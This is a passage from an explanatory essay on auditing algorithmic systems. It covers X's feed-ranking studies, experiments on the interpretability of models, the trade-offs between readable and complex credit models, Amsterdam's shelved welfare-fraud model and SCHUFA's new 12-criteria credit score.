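An auditor with access to the platform's logs can find the stage responsible for a problem by measuring the same quantity after each stage. Suppose hostile posts make up 10% of all eligible posts, 11% of the candidates, 18% of the posts after ranking and 17% after the last filter. Most of the increase comes from ranking. The auditor can then rank the same candidates again with a lower weight for replies. If the share after ranking falls to 12%, the weight accounts for most of the increase, and the auditor doesn't need to explain every prediction. This comparison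 covers only the immediate effect, since users would react differently to the new feed and their reactions would change the system's later inputs.

### Test accounts and donated feeds

Without logs, auditors must work from what users see. They can create test accounts that differ in one respect, such as the politicians they follow, and compare the feeds. The *Wall Street Journal*'s simulated shoppers were an early version of this method. Feeds change from one visit to the next, so auditors also need a pair of identical accounts for every comparison. If identical accounts share 80% of their posts and accounts that follow different politicians share 65%, the choice of politicians accounts for about 15 points of the difference.

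Test accounts let the auditor control the inputs, but they are unusual users. A new account has almost no history, which X's network mainly relies on, and a script that builds up a history may not behave like a person. How an account reaches a post can matter too. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in the user's home feed. If a test account opened posts through direct links and reported them, those reports would therefore have very little effect on ranking.

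Real users can donate data by installing a browser extension that records their feeds or by sending the auditor their own files. X has begun testing a tool called "Under the Hood" that lets some users download a monthly summary of the labels that may have limited their posts. An auditor who collected many of these summaries could look for groups of authors who receive a label unusually often. But people who volunteer may differ from other users, and the summaries contain only totals.

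An auditor with donated feeds usually knows little about the inputs that produced them. The method that Rawal and colleagues used on Amazon's rankings can still help, because it can also measure how well a characteristic that isn't an input predicts the output. They demonstrated this on a language model that filtered resumes, by adding each applicant's race, gender and politics to the data. An auditor of a feed could similarly add a rating of each post's hostility. The result would show whether hostile posts rank higher, but not whether their hostility causes the higher ranking.

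Several studies compare the algorithm's choices with a simpler feed for the same user. In the preregistered study *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranking with a newest-first feed. Twitter's ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to a political out-group.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked whether X shows people what they care about. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They rated the posts in each user's "For You" feed and in the "Following" feed, which contains only posts from accounts the user has chosen.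 Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. Users were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with, which would explain the result even if the algorithm predicted engagement accurately.

With this baseline, the comparison cannot separate the effect of candidate collection from that of ranking, because the "For You" feed both adds posts by strangers and ranks posts differently. Comparing only posts by accounts that the user follows would come closer to isolating the effect of ranking.

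### Experiments on real feeds

Comparing two feeds shows what the algorithm selects, but not how it affects people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. The 4,965 participants (Nature Asia, 2026) answered surveys before and after. A browser extension recorded the content of feeds, so the researchers could also see what the algorithm had changed.

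Gauthier and colleagues report that switching users from a chronological feed to the algorithm increased engagement. It also made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no effect on which party they said they supported. The algorithm showed more conservative posts and more posts by activists, and ranked traditional news outlets lower.

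Switching off X's algorithm had little effect on users who already had it. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* attributes this to users still following accounts the algorithm had shown them, which changed what their chronological feeds contained. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms had only switched the algorithm off, and found no political effects. An auditor who ran only that test on X could have concluded that its algorithm had no political influence.

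The experiment tested the system as a whole, so it can't show whether candidate collection, the predictions or the weights caused the shift. It also tested the 2023 system, which X has since replaced. A platform could isolate the weights' effect by giving a random group of users a lower weight for replies and leaving everything else unchanged. Outsiders can rarely do this, but they can reorder a feed in the user's browser.

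Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users set sliders for the values they wanted to see and reordered their X feeds in the browser to match. The new order agreed with X's on about 53% of pairs of posts (an average Kendall's tau of 0.06), little better than chance. Users recognized the feed that matched their settings 72.6% of the time with one slider active and 61.5% with several. Reordering in the browser tests only the last steps of ranking, because it can't add posts that X never collected or had already filtered out.

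## What reviewers can take in, and when to use a simpler system

When people reordered their X feeds by values, they recognized the right feed less often when several sliders were active than when only one was. Audit readers have a similar problem. An auditor of a 315-input score can collect hundreds of correct findings, but a regulator or judge can act on only a few, and extra detail can make it harder to notice what is wrong.

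### Experiments with visible and hidden models

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. In the first, all 1,250 participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway. A fifth of them had no model, and the others saw a linear model's predicted prices. Some learned that the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others that it used all eight facts. Some also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom. For ordinary apartments, everyone who saw the model got the same predictions, so any differences between these groups came from the presentation.

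After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new one, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw two weights guessed the model's predictions best, and those who saw eight guessed worst, behind even the participants who saw none. People did not follow the simple, visible model any more closely than the hidden one with eight inputs, although on ordinary apartments they would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price.

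The last two apartments tested whether participants noticed the model's mistakes. The weight on bathrooms was so large that the model overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who saw the weights stayed closer to this inflated price than those who did not. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model gave the most accurate estimates.

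A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country, had much the same results. The other two experiments suggest remedies. When 1,000 new participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, those who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting its mistakes. In the last experiment, some of the 800 participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved their estimates, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people had overlooked what was odd about the apartment because the weights overloaded them with information.

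The participants were members of the public, not auditors, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that data scientists or experts in a field might behave differently. The researchers themselves used the readable model's weights to work out which apartments it would overprice. Visible weights may therefore help an auditor who is searching for faults but distract a caseworker who is judging a single case. If so, the two need different material about the same model.

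### A report that readers can check

These results favor a short report, with the full stand-in model in an appendix. The report should describe the few main effects that change the most decisions, treating closely related inputs as one. It should also give the size of each important interaction and point out known failures, since readers may not notice them in a list of weights. Each finding needs a test that could prove it wrong, so the operator or a second auditor can check it without repeating the whole audit.

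Suppose an auditor has examined a lender's model with 315 inputs. The lender refuses applicants whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. After stating the question, the version of the model and the source of the test cases, the report could present its main findings like this:

| Finding | Share of applicants | Query that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| For people using less than 80% of their credit limit, a missed payment in the past year adds 0.5 to the log-odds | 18% | Add a missed payment to 1,000 such records that have none. The average change is outside 0.4 to 0.6. |
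| For people with no missed payment, using more than 80% of the limit adds 0.4 | 11% | Raise credit use from 50% to 90% in 1,000 such records. The average change is outside 0.3 to 0.5. |
| Having both adds a further 0.7 | 4% | Query all four combinations for 1,000 people. The average extra effect is outside 0.5 to 0.9. |
| The system treats a blank income field as an income of zero | 1.5% | Enter a zero in 300 records with a blank. Any score changes. |
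| Changing only the recorded sex never changes a decision | 100% | Find one record in which it does. |

The first two findings include the values of the other input, so the reader knows how the auditor divided the effects. The report should also translate log-odds into decisions. If an applicant with a 4% risk then misses a payment and uses most of their credit limit, their predicted risk would be 9% if the two effects added up. With the interaction, it is 17%, so the applicant is refused only because of the interaction.

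If the auditor finds that something never happens, the report should also state how many records the auditor tried. If the auditor makes a claim about the world, such as that the predicted risk for young applicants is too high, the report should name the repayment records that could refute it.

The auditor can test the report on its readers the way Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested their participants. A few reviewers read the report, predict the model's decisions for ten new applicants, and say which ones look wrong. At least two of the ten should involve a known failure. If reviewers predict the ordinary cases well but miss the failures, the report needs clearer warnings rather than more detail. It also makes sense to ask reviewers which effects they expect before they read the report, because people in the apartment experiments corrected mistakes better after they had committed to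 their own estimate.

### Models that people can read directly

An operator could avoid much of this work by using a model that needs no separate explanation. Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions and objects to stand-ins because they can be wrong about the original. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, cites Rudin's argument that the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy is often unnecessary. The stroke models support that argument, since the logistic regression and the additive model predicted about as well as the trees and the neural network.

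An additive model with pair terms is the most flexible of the common readable designs. The best-known version is the explainable boosting machine. Training improves one input's curve at a time in many small steps, then finds the pairs of inputs that would most reduce the remaining error and adds a surface for each. A reader can look up an applicant's value on every curve and surface and add up the results. But a model with 315 inputs can have 315 curves, far more than anyone can keep in mind.

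A point score is simpler. It gives a whole number of points for each condition a person meets, so anyone can add up the total on paper. Rounding the weights to whole points loses some accuracy. If one point stands for 0.2 log-odds, rounding changes each weight by at most 0.1. With 12 conditions, the total could be off by up to 1.2 log-odds, but the errors usually partly cancel out.

A designer can keep hundreds of inputs without showing them all at once by grouping them into sub-scores, such as one for payment history and one for current debt. Suppose a model sorts 300 inputs into 12 groups of 25 and adds up the sub-scores. A reviewer can start with 12 numbers and open only the groups that affect the decision. If inputs can interact only within their own group, there are 3,600 possible pairwise interactions instead of 44,850. The design works badly when inputs in different groups interact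 in important ways, and a sub-score with a sensible name can still contain an odd rule.

Krishnamoorthy instead sets a limit on the size of the model in advance. The method first divides each input's values into a few ranges. It then scores every pair of inputs by how much more they reveal about the outcome together than separately:

pair score = I(x₁, x₂; y) − I(x₁; y) − I(x₂; y)

Here I measures how much the inputs reduce uncertainty about the outcome y. Suppose y is "yes" when exactly one of two independent, evenly split yes/no inputs is "yes". Neither input alone reveals anything about y, but the two together determine it, so the pair score is one bit, the highest possible for a yes/no outcome. Finally, the method keeps only a fixed number of components and fits a logistic regression to them. One version adds high-scoring pairs to the model as combined conditions, such as "age over 60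 and high blood pressure", and the other adds them as formulas, such as the product of two inputs.

Krishnamoorthy compared both versions with four other methods on 24 real datasets, some of them about credit risk, and 16 artificial ones. The table shows each model's average size and average C statistic.

| Method | Components | C statistic, all 40 datasets | C statistic, 24 real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
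| Explainable boosting machine | 3,273 | 0.919 | 0.908 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 3,415 | 0.917 | 0.909 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,708 | 0.917 | 0.908 |
| RuleFit, which extracts rules from trees | 131 | 0.912 | 0.900 |
| Fixed budget, combined conditions | 122 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| Fixed budget, pair formulas | 120 | 0.905 | 0.898 |

The largest difference, 1.4 percentage points, means that the smaller model would rank about 14 more of every 1,000 pairs of people in the wrong order, but it has far fewer components to check. If a reviewer needs five minutes per component, checking 120 takes 10 hours and checking 3,415 takes about 285. Krishnamoorthy suggests that organizations set the limit to the number of components their reviewers can examine.

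The count is only a rough measure of a reviewer's work, as Krishnamoorthy acknowledges. It treats every entry in an explainable boosting machine's tables as a component, but a person would see many entries together as one curve. RuleFit's rules tend to have more conditions than the combined conditions in the budgeted models. Nobody tested whether people understood the smaller models better. In the apartment experiments, eight weights were too many for some purposes, so a model with 120 components may be practical to check piece by piece but impossible to grasp as a whole.

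The fixed-budget method did best where its pair search mattered most. On an artificial dataset with two interacting pairs hidden among 100 inputs, the version with pair formulas had a C statistic of 0.960, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost and 0.956 for the explainable boosting machine. But its formulas can't represent every kind of interaction, and on another dataset where none of them fitted the pattern, it reached only 0.710, while the version with combined conditions reached 0.997.

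### The argument for auditing a complex model instead

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers what a regulator should look at when it can't take in the whole model. It argues that requiring fully transparent models can reduce accuracy unnecessarily, and that regulators can often do better by allowing complex models and auditing them in the right place. Blattner also co-wrote the FinRegLab evaluation of credit tools, which addresses a different question.

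In their theory, a lender wants the most accurate predictions possible. A regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap between groups, and can understand only a short summary of the lender's model, which is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few inputs. The regulator can either require a model simple enough to read in full, or allow any model but dictate the coefficients in the summary. In the second case, the lender chooses the most accurate model whose summary has those coefficients.

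A small example shows why the choice of summary matters. Suppose that half of all applicants rent, half have missed a payment, and the two are independent. The regulator wants every renter's predicted risk lowered by 4 percentage points, because renting is a proxy for ethnic origin.

| Applicant | Lender's preferred prediction | Regulator's preferred prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, no missed payment | 5% | 5% |
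| Owner, missed payment | 15% | 15% |
| Renter, no missed payment | 9% | 5% |
| Renter, missed payment | 25% | 21% |

Suppose the regulator can take in a summary based on only one input. If it chooses renting as that input, it requires an average prediction of 13% for renters and 10% for owners. The lender's averages are 17% and 10%, so the lender has to lower the average for renters by 4 points. It loses the least accuracy by subtracting 4 points from every renter's prediction, which gives the regulator exactly what it wanted.

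A tool built to explain as much of the model's behavior as possible would choose missed payments instead, because they account for most of the variation in the lender's predictions. The regulator would then require average predictions of 18% for people with a missed payment and 5% for people without one. The lender would subtract 2 points from everyone's prediction, which would leave each one 2 points away from the regulator's preference. A simple model that used only missed payments would predict 18% and 5%, which would be right for everyone without a missed payment and 3 points off for everyone with one. The average squared error is 0 for the audit of renting, 4 for the audit of missed payments, 4.5 for the simple model, and 8 with no regulation.

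Blattner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let L be the lender's preferred prediction and R the regulator's. A complex model with an audit is better for the regulator than a simple model if:

average of (L − R − best linear fit to L − R)² < average of (R − best linear fit to R)²

Auditing a complex system is better than using a simpler one if the disagreement is easier to summarize than the regulator's whole ideal model. The best inputs to audit are those that best explain the disagreement. For a gap between groups, these are the inputs that best predict group membership, even if they predict default poorly.

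That does not contradict the FinRegLab evaluation, in which tools that looked only for predictors of race did badly at a different task, finding the inputs responsible for an existing gap. Here, the regulator dictates how the predictions must vary with the chosen inputs, which changes the predictions whether or not the original model relied on those inputs.

A rule requiring simple models can create a conflict between parties who would otherwise agree. Suppose a hospital and a software vendor agree on every patient's risk, but the hospital's patients are older than those in the vendor's training data. A flexible model can fit both age groups. If the model has to be a straight line, the vendor will choose the line that best fits the younger patients, and that line may fit the hospital's patients badly.

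Blattner and colleagues tested their theory on about 300,000 credit records of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 518 inputs, and their regulator's summary used five of them. The simple alternative was a linear regression on five inputs. They approved applicants whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85% and compared approval rates between minority applicants and everyone else, inferring minority status from names and addresses.

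| Lender's model | Approval gap, percentage points | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no restriction | 4.5 | 0.093 |
| Linear regression on five inputs | 1.8 | 0.110 |
| Boosted trees, audit of average behavior | 0.9 | 0.103 |
| Boosted trees, audit aimed at the group gap | About 0 | 0.103 |

The targeted audit nearly removed the gap and increased the squared error by about 10%, whereas the simple model left a larger gap and increased the error by 18%. In a second test, the regulator cared only about how well the model would predict in a recession. The targeted audit again served the regulator better, with a squared error in the recession of 0.156, compared with 0.196 for the simple model. The paper's figures imply that the lender does worse with the complex model in this test, although Blattner and colleagues say that both sides gain from it. If good times count for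 80% and the recession for 20%, as they do for the lender, its error is 0.131 with the audited trees and 0.123 with its own simple model.

The comparison is also a weak test of Rudin's proposal. A linear regression on five inputs is much cruder than an additive model with pair terms, which predicted as well as boosted trees in Krishnamoorthy's tests. A targeted audit works only if the regulator already knows what the conflict of interest is about. It could close an approval gap but miss the system treating a blank income field as zero, because that is a mistake rather than a conflict of interest. A lender with something to hide could also meet the audit's requirements on the five coefficients and put the unwanted effect elsewhere in the model.

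The operator can settle part of this dispute for a given system by training a readable model on the same data and comparing how well the two models predict later outcomes. Suppose a lender approves 80,000 people a year with either model, and 4.0% default with the complex one and 4.2% with the readable one. The readable model then leads to 160 more defaults a year. If each default loses the lender €3,000, the total is €480,000 a year. The lender and regulator can weigh that against the cost of auditing the complex model and the harm from faults the audit would miss. If the models predict equally well, as in the stroke trial, there is little reason to keep the one that is harder to read.

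### Amsterdam's readable fraud model

Amsterdam tried to build a better welfare-fraud score than Rotterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes an explainable boosting machine with only 15 inputs, none of which explicitly recorded gender or ethnic background. The model scored new benefit applications, and those above 0.56 went to an investigator. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, and avoid bias.

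The journalists got the code and documents as soon as they asked. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them counts for each group. The journalists had to trust those counts, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

Having a readable model did not settle whether it was fair. The answer depended on the measure, as these results for the first version show:

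| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among everyone in the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply that, according to the city's labels, about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones had something to investigate. When these rates differ, making one measure equal usually makes another less equal. The labels were also partly subjective, so the difference in rates may reflect bias.

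The city wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly, so it chose to equalize the share of each whole group that was wrongly flagged. It retrained the model with different weights on past cases. Among the cases labeled worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with Western nationalities and less to those with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse among the other cases. This removed most of the difference between the two nationality groups in tests, but increased the difference between full-time parents and other applicants.

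From June to August 2023, the city used the retrained model on all new applications. The bias reversed, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of an investigation finding a problem barely changed. The city announced in late November 2023 that it was shelving the project.

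Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so a model trained on those cases would probably score ordinary applicants too high. Raising the threshold could have led to fewer investigations, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed.

An auditor could have read all 15 curves and still not have predicted these results, because the curves show who will get a high score but not which flags will turn out to be wrong among next year's applicants. Amsterdam's experience is also a warning for regulators who want to follow Blattner and colleagues. The city knew which gap it wanted to close and closed most of it in tests, but the correction did not hold for new applicants. Both a readable model and a targeted correction therefore need testing on new cases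 before anyone relies on them.

### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

In March 2026, the German credit bureau SCHUFA replaced scores that used about 100 criteria with a point score that uses 12. The bureau holds data on about 68 million people, nearly all adults in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organizations. *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that people can see the criteria and calculate the score themselves. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score and says that consumers and companies now see the same number.

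A published point score makes some of an auditor's work trivial. Anyone can work out how many points an applicant loses for a missed payment, and whether that number depends on anything else, without querying the bureau. Applicants can also check the bureau's arithmetic. According to Biallo (2026), SCHUFA says the score does not use age, origin, gender or name. But any of the 12 criteria could be a proxy for one of these, and an auditor would still need data on real people to check for proxies or errors.

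More seriously, a lender may not rely on the published score alone. In September 2026, the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA also has other, less transparent products (summarized in Hesse 2026, *Neuer Schufa-Score*). Since summer 2025, the bureau has offered banks a separate mortgage score, which they request about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get information drawn from a pool of 40 criteria. The consumer federation and the research group AlgorithmWatch object that people cannot examine these assessments as they can the new score.

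SCHUFA denies that it broke a promise. It says it never committed to offering only one score, and that the new one will replace six industry scores, such as those for banking and telecommunications, by the end of 2028. Until then, the old and new scores exist side by side. An auditor of a German lender should therefore start by asking which scores and additional data the lender obtained for each application, then rerun a sample of decisions with them. If the 12-criteria score alone doesn't reproduce the decisions, something else contributed to them.

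The mortgage score is older than the simple score, so the switch did not cause it. But Blattner and colleagues' argument suggests why such products might persist. If a simple score leaves out information that helps predict default, lenders have a reason to get that information elsewhere. A rule requiring one score to be readable may then move the complexity to another part of the decision, where it is harder to find. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover everything that contributes to the decision.

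German courts have not yet settled how much SCHUFA must disclose about its scoring. On October 21, 2026, the Federal Court of Justice set aside earlier rulings in four cases about the information SCHUFA gives consumers, and a court in Dresden must rehear them, according to ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026).
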